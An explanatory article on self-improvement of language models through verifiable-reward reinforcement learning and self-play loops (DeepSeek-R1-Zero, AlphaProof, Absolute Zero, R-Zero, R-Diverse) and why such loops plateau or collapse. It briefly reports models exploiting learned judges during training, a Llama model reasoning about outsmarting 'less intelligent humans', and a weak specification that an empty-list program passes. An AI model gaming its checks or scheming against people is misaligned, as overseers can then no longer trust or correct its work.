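| Generative models collapse | Synthetic data replace real data, and nothing corrects them | Largely avoidable for errors, but not automatically for lost variety |
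| The gap closes after a few rounds | The model judges its own answers | The gap stays open on problems that the model solves only some of the time |

The loss of variety is easy to overlook because every answer in the training set may be correct. Suppose a model solves a type of problem by algebra 90% of the time and by geometry 10% of the time, and both methods always work. The verifier accepts every solution, so it does not protect the rarer method. If the model retrains on small samples of its own solutions, it may lose geometry by chance, though it might need that method for a harder problem.

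A perfect verifier also can't help with a problem that the model never solves, since there is no right answer to keep. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, 128 attempts produce at least one right answer about 72% of the time. If it succeeds on one in 100,000, that falls to about 0.1%, so the system needs easier problems, more attempts or a better way of searching.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the ways of checking a model's work, from formal proof checkers at the top to the model's own judgment at the bottom. They observe that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement where the checks are stronger. In their account, self-training works for code and mathematics and degrades where nobody can check the answers. This is their interpretation of a young literature, about three-quarters of it from 2026, rather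 than a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with what we would expect from the gap.

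## What does training on checkable maths and code show?

The best-documented case of a language model learning from a reliable check is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek announced in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a base model by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) without first teaching it to imitate worked solutions, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

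### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters. In each training step it received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. Each answer contained reasoning followed by a final result in a fixed format. For a maths problem, the reward was 1 if the result matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, a computer ran the code on a set of tests. A second reward depended only on whether the model had put its reasoning between the right tags. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

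Guo and colleagues did not train another neural network to judge the answers, because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges during long training runs.

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the answers to a question with each other. If answer i has the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose the model writes 8 answers and 2 of them are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes every part of the right answers somewhat more likely and every part of the wrong answers somewhat less likely. A cap limits how much a single update can change these probabilities, and a small penalty keeps the model close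 to a recent copy of itself.

If all 8 answers are wrong or all 8 are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A rare success has the largest effect, with one right answer among 16 getting an advantage of about +3.87.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the human contestants' average. The model's answers also became much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although it was rewarded only for the result and the format. At one point in training, it suddenly started using the word "wait" far more often.

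### What was still human

The "pure reinforcement learning" that Guo and colleagues describe was only the last stage of training. DeepSeek-V3-Base had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and that training on so much reasoning enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned indirectly from other AI systems.

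The problems came mostly from people too. The maths set had about 26,000 questions from exams and competitions, each with a reference answer. The other sets had 17,000 programming-competition tasks, 8,000 bugs from real software projects, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, some of them generated by a program. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because proofs written in ordinary language are hard to check automatically.

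DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the public version, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek had people and another model rewrite several thousand of R1-Zero's correct answers in a more natural style. An early version trained on these answers scored 59.0% on AIME, and the finished model, after more reinforcement learning, scored 79.8%. R1-Zero had scored only about two points less without the rewritten answers. The human editing made the model much more pleasant to use, but it doesn't seem to have been important for its mathematics.

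### Learning without a search

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and AlphaGo Zero both learned from the results of their own attempts, but AlphaGo Zero learned much more from each one because its search usually provided a better target for every move. RLVR normally has no such search. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so if a correct solution contains one clever step and a page of useless algebra, training reinforces both. Training comes to favour the clever step only over many answers, because that step appears more often in the correct ones.

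AlphaGo Zero's opponent also improved as it did, whereas DeepSeek's set of problems stayed the same. Once a model solves a problem every time, someone has to find a harder one.

A right-or-wrong check provides at most one bit of information, like the result of a game of Go. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers in training (10,400 steps with 512 answers each), roughly the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. The checks therefore provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.67 megabytes, less than a typical phone photo.

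The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes a more general version of this calculation in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). During pretraining, a model receives the actual next token after each prediction. This provides up to 16 bits of information per token at first and perhaps 3 bits once the model predicts well. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives feedback on whether its answer was right, which provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. An AI agent on a longer programming task might write a million tokens first. Ord concludes that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of computing by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

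These figures are upper limits, as Ord says, so a model may learn less from either kind of training. Giving partial credit would provide more than one bit per answer. The bits also differ in value, since knowing whether an attempt succeeded is almost always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a comment on a discussion board rarely is.

Ord's best guess is that the lack of information reduces breadth rather than depth. A model can become extremely good at the tasks it trains on, as AlphaGo Zero did, without improving much at anything else. Pretraining produced abilities that surprised even the companies releasing the models, and he expects fewer such surprises as reinforcement learning makes up more of training.

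A blog post, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), tries to explain why reinforcement learning works so well with so little information. The method can produce large gains in as few as ten updates, and it works better than training a model to imitate its own successful answers, even though imitation provides a signal at every token. The post's explanation, which it calls speculative, is that the few bits from reinforcement learning all concern success at the task, while most of the bits from predicting text concern details that hardly matter. A few relevant bits can make a precise change to a model that can almost do the task already, but they can't teach it a language from scratch.

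This would explain why the method needs a strong base model, and why developers now often add a stage of "mid-training" on text that resembles the later tasks. According to the post, AlphaZero needed so much practice because reinforcement learning had to supply everything it knew. But AlphaZero is a poor example of learning from few bits of information, because its search gave it a detailed target for every move.

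In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's published results to compare the gains from giving a model more computing power when it answers a question with the gains from more reinforcement learning beforehand. He estimates that increasing the first by a factor of 100 improves scores about as much as increasing the second by a factor of 10,000. The research organisation Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that this estimate depends heavily on a chart with few data points and no numbers on its horizontal axis. In one study, performance rose more than twice as steeply with other algorithms as with GRPO, so reinforcement learning may now need much less computing power for the same gain than it did for OpenAI's first reasoning models.

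### Does the training create new abilities?

Epoch AI also says that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they couldn't do before, however much computing power they were given when run. Other researchers think it mostly makes models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. This matters for self-improvement because a method that only brings out existing abilities can't improve a model further once it has brought them all out.

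Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k at a large k gives an idea of which problems it can solve at all.

A model can improve on one of these measures and get worse on the other. The table gives an invented example with ten problems:

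| Model | Success rate on six easier problems | Success rate on four harder problems | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 1% | 3.4% | 97% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 54% | 60% |

Most users would much prefer the second model, but it can no longer solve the four harder problems, which the first model occasionally solves.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1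 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

The base models could solve almost every problem that the trained models could. Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base models would produce the trained models' answers, and found that it was quite high. But they did this for only two AIME problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k results.

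Lucky guesses are a serious problem for this kind of test. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have about a 23% chance of including the right one. To check for this, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on problems it rarely solved. On an easier set of maths problems, the model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 they checked. On AIME, it had one for 5 out of 6, leaving out an unclear case. The results for programming were similar, and a full set of tests is very hard to pass by guessing. Luck therefore explains little of the result, though the AIME sample is tiny.

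Yue and colleagues also tried six versions of the training algorithm, including GRPO, and all gave similar results. Each version's pass@1 score was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so none came close to making the base model's occasional successes reliable.

A model trained instead on a stronger model's written solutions did better than its base model at every k the researchers tested. This training, called distillation, brings in outside information. The researchers conclude that the RLVR methods of the time stayed within the base model's limits, but they leave open whether much longer training would change this.

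### Longer training and combined skills

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) tested longer training by running a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 maths, code, science and logic problems. To keep the model from settling too early on a few ways of answering, they penalised it for moving too far from a reference copy and replaced that copy from time to time. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the original was weakest, and on some maths problems that the original already handled well, training brought little or no gain when the models were allowed many attempts. The original had itself learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the study doesn't show a base model going beyond human text on its own. But it does show that Yue and colleagues' result clearly doesn't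 hold for every task and every length of training.

Another way to go beyond the base model is to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using invented functions that change a string of letters and have meaningless names, so the model could not have met them in pretraining. After the model had learned what each function does, reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions helped it solve problems that combined more. Neither training on single functions nor imitating correct solutions to the combined problems had this effect.

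Combining skills could produce something that looks like a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is only about 0.02%, so training would have almost no correct solutions to reward. But the model will solve a similar 5-step problem about 3% of the time, which is enough to learn from. If training on these shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will solve the 20-step problem 36% of the time.

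Much of the dispute is about whether to say that this training only made the model more reliable at steps it already knew, or that it enabled the model to solve a problem it couldn't before. Either description fits, though anyone who needs the solution will probably prefer the second. The remaining factual question is whether RLVR can also teach steps that the base model almost never takes.

Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems for *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, because outsiders don't know exactly what text most models were pretrained on. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the new problems were at the edge of what the model could do. It could also improve results on problems set in an unfamiliar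 kind of story, but only if the model had seen at least a little of that kind in pretraining. The models and problems were very simple, but this is the most direct evidence on the question because the researchers controlled everything the models had read.

These results are fairly consistent. Training on problems that a model can often solve makes it more reliable, but sometimes makes it less likely to find rarer solutions. Training on problems at the edge of its abilities can extend them. AlphaGo Zero's training produced skill from nothing, but none of these studies shows RLVR doing the same. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because even a random game of Go has a winner, whereas a model that writes random text will almost never solve a maths problem.

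*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) starts from the same limitation. It first uses repeated sampling to find problems at or just beyond a model's limit. A teacher then gives the model guidance on these problems, and reinforcement learning makes the new way of solving them reliable. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from three families. The method gets past the base model's limit, but the teacher's guidance comes from outside the training loop, so the result is little evidence of whether a model could do the same alone.

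### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that is the closest counterpart to AlphaZero in mathematics. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It treats proving as a game in which the position is the list of statements that still need a proof, each move is a line of proof that changes the list, and the program wins when the list is empty. It searches and learns much as AlphaZero does.

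A program that proves theorems needs theorems to work on, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems written by people into some 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove. Many translations were imperfect, but AlphaProof could still learn from them because a mistranslated problem is a precise statement, and Lean can check a proof of it.

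AlphaProof's network started by learning from code and mathematical text, and then from proofs that people had written in Lean. It therefore shares AlphaZero's search and reliable verifier, but unlike AlphaZero, it didn't start from random moves.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A second DeepMind program solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score. People had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and the programs took up to three days for a problem, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof made up many variations and trained on them before returning to the original. Neither program solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting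 and arrangement.

AlphaProof shows that AlphaZero's method can work in a field with infinitely many possible moves, as long as a computer can check the result. Because Lean rejects faulty proofs, AlphaProof also avoids a weakness of training on final answers, which can reward a model for reaching the right number by faulty reasoning.

### Mathematics in 2026

The models in Yue and colleagues' experiments are far behind those of 2026. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of research-level maths problems whose answers a program can check. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI had corrected many of the problems and removed some in the meantime, so the scores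 aren't exactly comparable, but these changes can't account for much of the difference.

Several companies now report results on maths questions that nobody had answered before, as well as on benchmarks like FrontierMath, whose answers are known. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists results by GPT-6 Astra in fields such as high-dimensional geometry, group theory and lattice cryptography, and mentions advances reported by Anthropic and Google.

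The best-checked of these results came in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten problems, each open for at least ten years. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the mathematical arguments, while people helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean. Lean programmers write "sorry" wherever a step still lacks a proof, and Quartz (2026) reported that the ten proofs don't contain the word. OpenAI claimed it spent less than $2,000 on each problem, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

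In September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a prize of $1 million. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model worked on it for about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying the solution took another 17 hours. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If the mathematicians are right, the result depended on very recent human work and would be a poor example of AI making progress by itself.

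### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that the same model had largely written. They cover 372 groups of related results in fields from algebra to theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the most striking claims, including proofs of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis and of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems are hard for computers to solve even approximately. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed these claims.

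OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Even if every manuscript settled a different problem, the success rate would be about 18%. This is remarkable for open questions, but it means most attempts didn't lead to a published result. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve too.

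About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 700 AI mathematics manuscripts have a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that results without formal proofs may contain errors. Sutherland expects most of them to turn out correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain mistakes, possibly serious ones.

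The first errors emerged within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims or clarify assumptions. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit discovered the problems.

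Independent checks had covered only a small part of the collection when these accounts appeared. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts connected to his field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one of those had a formal proof. Some papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and said he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor.

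A formal proof removes most of the doubt about whether an argument is valid. Somebody still has to check that the statement in Lean matches the question mathematicians had asked, and the proof doesn't show that the result is important. But a reader who trusts the formal statement can know the result is true without understanding a badly written proof, so the formalised results are much stronger evidence than the rest.

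These results weaken the view that a language model can only repeat what people have written, since nobody had written the formally verified proofs before. They don't settle the dispute about RLVR, because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's name, its training data or the prompts. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the success came from reinforcement learning, from human mathematics in the pretraining text, or from problems or solutions that experts wrote for training. They also can't sample the base model hundreds of times to see whether it would have found the same proofs. The experiments that can separate these causes use much weaker models whose weights are public.

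It isn't clear whether people asked all the questions. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suggested that the model may have posed these itself. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked about this.

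## Can a language model set its own problems and keep improving?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on a fixed set of problems that people had collected. Several research groups have had the model write its own problems instead. Usually, a proposer writes problems and a solver, which may be the same model with different instructions, tries to answer them. The proposer gets a higher reward for problems near the limit of what the solver can do, so the problems should get harder as the solver improves, much as AlphaGo Zero's opponent got stronger.

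### How Absolute Zero writes and checks its problems

The Absolute Zero Reasoner, which Zhao and colleagues built to test their idea, uses one language model for both roles. Its Python puzzles come in three types:

| Type of task | What the solver sees | What it has to find | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | The output | Compares it with the real output |
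| Abduction | Program and output | An input that produces this output | Runs the program on the proposed input |
| Induction | Half of the input–output pairs and a short description | The program | Runs the proposed program on the other half |

The researchers gave the system one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The base model then wrote an initial set of problems. During training, the prompt for each deduction or abduction task includes a few of the model's earlier problems and an instruction to produce something different. A filter rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice.

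If the solver succeeds on a share r of its attempts at a problem, the proposer's reward is

1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1.

Suppose the solver attempts each problem eight times. A problem it solves six times earns the proposer 0.25, and one it solves only once earns 0.875. A problem it always or never solves earns nothing. The proposer's reward is therefore highest for problems the solver can barely do, and drops to zero if they are slightly harder.

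One of the model's own abduction tasks shows how this works. The program keeps a running total of a list of numbers, looks for two totals that differ by a given target, and returns the earlier one. The solver was given the output, 1, and had to find a list and target that would produce it. It first tried the list 1, 2 with a target of 1, but the running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2. After several more failures, it tried the list 2, −1, 1, again with a target of 1. The totals are 2, 1 and 2. The third is 1 more than the second, so the program returns the second, which is 1. The proposer had used a different input, but this one passed the Python check because it gives the right output.

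A proposer can set problems that it couldn't solve itself. For example, a short program can quickly multiply two large primes, while recovering them from the product may be practically impossible. Python can still check an answer by multiplying the factors. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that this gap in difficulty between setting and solving problems gives the model something to learn. The problems must still be within the solver's reach, though.

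### What the training achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested the system on standard programming and maths benchmarks. One comparison covers three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that specialise in code:

| Parameters | Programming, before and after | Maths, before and after | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
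| 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |

Larger models gained more overall, but only because of maths. In programming, the 14-billion-parameter model gained slightly less than the smallest one. The large maths gains are surprising because the models practised only on Python puzzles. Other models trained on human-selected programming problems gained just 0.65 points in maths on average.

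Some of this gain probably comes from ability that the base models already had but rarely showed. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the general 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained without Absolute Zero, scored 37.0 on the same maths tests, close to the 39.1 in the table.

Zhao and colleagues also report that their best 7-billion-parameter model beat every comparable model trained on human-selected problems, scoring 50.4 overall against 48.6 for the strongest rival. But the two models started from different versions of Qwen. The rival started from the general version and trained on 57,000 maths problems. Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from that same version. Its score of 50.4 came from the code version, from which the best model trained on human-selected problems scored 44.3. So self-written problems can compete with human-selected ones, but whether they are better depends on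 the starting model.

The researchers also tested how much the system gains from learning to set problems. They trained only the solver and prompted the current model to write the problems, and the overall score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. The base model had started at 39.8, so about four-fifths of the improvement didn't depend on training the proposer. Leaving out the earlier problems as examples lowered the score more, to 43.8, perhaps because the new problems were then less varied. The loop is therefore closer to ordinary RLVR with an endless supply of exercises than to a contest in which both sides have to improve.

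### Zero data after what?

Absolute Zero starts with a model already pretrained on human text. The model could propose a program that calculates a triangle's area with Heron's formula because its training text included the formula or something like it. People also designed the three task types, the instructions and the rewards.

The size of the gain depends on the base model. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the same procedure raised the overall score by only 3.2 points, from 16.0 to 19.2. This model also produced a chain of reasoning about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that training without human-written tasks still needs human oversight.

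Other claims of training without external data apply only from an even later stage. *CPMöbius* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes "data-free" training in which a Coach writes maths problems for a Player, but acknowledges that the term covers only the stage after the two begin working together. The Coach is a model that Alibaba had already specialised in maths, and the researchers trained it further on 4,000 outside examples.

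The data-free stage also uses human-written problems. After each update, the system measures the Player's accuracy on a fixed set of problems from an American maths competition and multiplies the Coach's reward by the change in accuracy. The Player never practises on these problems, but the correct answers influence which exercises the Coach learns to write. The method raised the average score of one 7-billion-parameter model by 4.9 points, a useful gain, but it relied on a fixed exam with an answer key, which is clearly external data.

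### R-Zero and the majority vote

Python can't check a word problem in ordinary English. R-Zero (Huang et al., 2025) doesn't use such a check. It starts with two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers each one several times. The Solver's most common answer to a question becomes the pseudo-label for that question, and training rewards the Solver for matching it.

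If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2 |p − ½|,

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. With ten answers, a question on which five agree earns the full 1, one on which eight agree earns 0.4, and one on which all ten agree earns 0.

The formula looks similar to Absolute Zero's, but p measures agreement, not correctness. Suppose the right answer is 41, and the Solver gives 42 five times, 41 three times, and two other answers once each. The Challenger gets the highest possible reward for this question. Training then makes 42 more likely and 41 less likely, so the next vote will probably be wrong by a bigger margin. The reward also steers the Challenger towards this kind of question, because an answer given five times in ten is less likely to be right than one given nine times in ten.

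Even so, R-Zero works well at first. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised the average maths score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6 to 49.1, and that of Qwen3-8B-Base from 49.2 to 54.7. Absolute Zero raised the same models to 46.4 and 52.7. Absolute Zero trained on code and R-Zero on maths, so this isn't a fair test of their ways of checking answers, but R-Zero evidently didn't need a reliable verifier for its early gains. A vote among the model's answers works as long as the model knows how to solve the problem and its mistakes are scattered, because the wrong answers then rarely match.

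The size of such gains depends heavily on how researchers measure the base model. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Li and colleagues report a score of 87.8 for the 4-billion-parameter model before R-Zero training. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports 72.6 for the same model. Both papers report 91 or 92 after training, so the gain is about 4 points in the first and 18 in the second. The most likely explanation is that the groups prompted the model or scored its answers differently, and that some of the larger gain came from the model learning to present answers in the expected form.

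### How long the gains last

The longest of these experiments is by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. They ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds, updating the Challenger and then the Solver in each one. At several points they had the model answer 500 new maths problems, eight times each:

| Round | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
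|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Accuracy peaked in round 4 and ended 14 points lower. The model lost both reliability and variety, whereas models in some RLVR experiments became more reliable while losing rare solutions. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so part of the decline could come from a change in how the model wrote its answers.

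But others found a similar decline with different tests. In the experiments for R-Diverse, the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 49.1 after three rounds of R-Zero to 42.9 after five, almost exactly where it had started. The 8-billion-parameter model only fell from 54.7 to 53.1 and kept most of its gain.

Wang and colleagues followed six methods, including Absolute Zero, for 15 rounds, and all of them improved, levelled off and then got worse. They saw the same pattern with a Llama model and on a programming benchmark. Unreliable pseudo-labels can't fully explain the decline, because Python ensures that the answers in Absolute Zero are right. It doesn't ensure that the problems stay varied or that practising on them still helps with maths.

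### What runs out

Wang and colleagues measured whether each round contained anything new. They trained a small language model, with 160 million parameters, on the questions and answers from one round. They then checked how well it predicted the text of the next. If L is the small model's average loss per token, the "learnable information gain" is

C = L(new round) − L(previous round).

A positive C means the new text contains patterns the small model hadn't seen. In the long R-Zero run, C reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked, and stayed near zero. In the six methods, C fell below a warning level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

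If the small model has learned the previous round's distribution exactly, C can be split into two parts:

C = D(new ‖ previous) + H(new) − H(previous).

D measures how much the new round differs from the previous one, and H is the entropy, or variety, of each round. C can therefore be zero either because the new round repeats the old one or because it has become narrower. Suppose half of the previous problems were algebra and half geometry, so that predicting the type of a problem took 1 bit. If the next round contains only algebra, predicting each type from the previous round's mix still takes 1 bit, and C is zero even though the loop has lost geometry. A low C is a bad sign in both cases, but a high C isn't necessarily good, because gibberish is also hard to predict.

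The measure works well as a warning. Wang and colleagues stopped training once C had stayed below a tenth of its initial value for two rounds. This raised the average final accuracy across the six methods from 39.0 to 46.3, less than a point below the result of picking the best round with hindsight. Stopping early prevents the damage, but it doesn't make the loop keep improving.

Liu and colleagues studied the same problem using epiplexity, the measure of how much structure a limited observer can extract from data. They trained a model on Absolute Zero's three types of task and estimated the epiplexity of the problems it wrote in each round. The estimates fluctuated without rising steadily. Meanwhile, the solver got worse and the problems collapsed into a few patterns. They conclude that a loop keeps improving only if learnable information increases from round to round. Their experiments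 are too small to establish this as a general rule. They also acknowledge that epiplexity is new and little tested, and that some of the structure it measures may be irrelevant to solving the task.

### Problems that only look new

R-Zero uses a repetition penalty to keep its questions varied. The penalty compares the questions' wording and lowers the reward for those that resemble many others in the same batch. Li and colleagues found that the penalty fell during training, which should have meant more variety, but repetition increased. They call this the "diversity illusion".

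The penalty compares questions only within the same batch, so the Challenger can repeat questions from earlier batches without being penalized. It also compares only their wording, so it can miss questions that pose the same problem in different words. For example, one question might describe a farm with 20 animals, all chickens or rabbits, that have 56 legs between them, and another might describe a car park with 20 vehicles, all motorbikes or cars, that have 56 wheels. Both reduce to x + y = 20 and 2x + 4y = 56, so the Solver learns nothing new from the second. When Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare new questions with the most similar earlier ones, it judged 71% of the new questions to be repeats at first and 84% later.

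R-Diverse keeps a record of all earlier questions. A second language model turns each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, so the same problem set on a farm or in a car park gives nearly the same program. The Challenger loses reward if a new question's program resembles the earlier ones. Earlier questions also make up 30% of the Solver's training set. The share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five, by which time R-Zero had lost nearly all its gains.

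The questions also got harder, as the loop is meant to make them. A Solver that had trained for one round could answer 55% of the first round's questions but only 41% of the fifth's. However, more than half of the questions were still repeats. And although R-Diverse improved steadily for five rounds, it is one of the six methods that eventually declined in Wang and colleagues' 15-round runs.

### What the remedies bring in from outside

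R-Diverse uses no human examples, but it uses two outside models, one to write the programs and one to compare them. Other remedies use more outside material. Yu and colleagues' R-Few gives the Challenger up to five human-written examples whenever it writes a question. R-Few also trains the Solver on some of these examples, giving them more weight than the model's own questions. SPICE bases each question on a document from a large collection and takes the answer from that document.

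Yu and colleagues compared these systems on nine benchmarks, five in mathematics and four covering general reasoning. They ran R-Zero themselves and took the figures for Absolute Zero and SPICE from an earlier paper:

| Training | What enters from outside after pretraining | Average, 4 billion parameters | Average, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python's answers | 46.9 | 52.8 |
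| R-Zero | Almost nothing | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | A collection of documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | About 232,000 human examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Every system that brings in human text does better than the two that don't. R-Few slightly outperforms General-Reasoner, which had 20 times as many examples, with the larger model but remains well behind it with the smaller one. The "minimal" supervision in the paper's title still amounts to thousands of problems, almost half as many as DeepSeek used for the maths part of R1-Zero's training. Yu and colleagues claim only that R-Few delays the plateau.

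After their alarm had stopped the loop, Wang and colleagues added outside problems similar to those the model was getting wrong. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average maths score from 53.6 to 55.7. The model could evidently still learn, so the loop must have stopped producing problems it could learn from.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses a stricter check. The proposer writes formal specifications, and the solver writes programs to meet them, along with any proofs needed to show that they do. A formal verifier can establish that a program meets its specification for every input, whereas running the program tests only the inputs tried. This solves the problem of wrong answers, but the proposer still has to find specifications worth meeting. A specification for a sorting program, for example, might require the output to be in increasing order but not that it contain the original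 items. A program that always returns an empty list would then pass.

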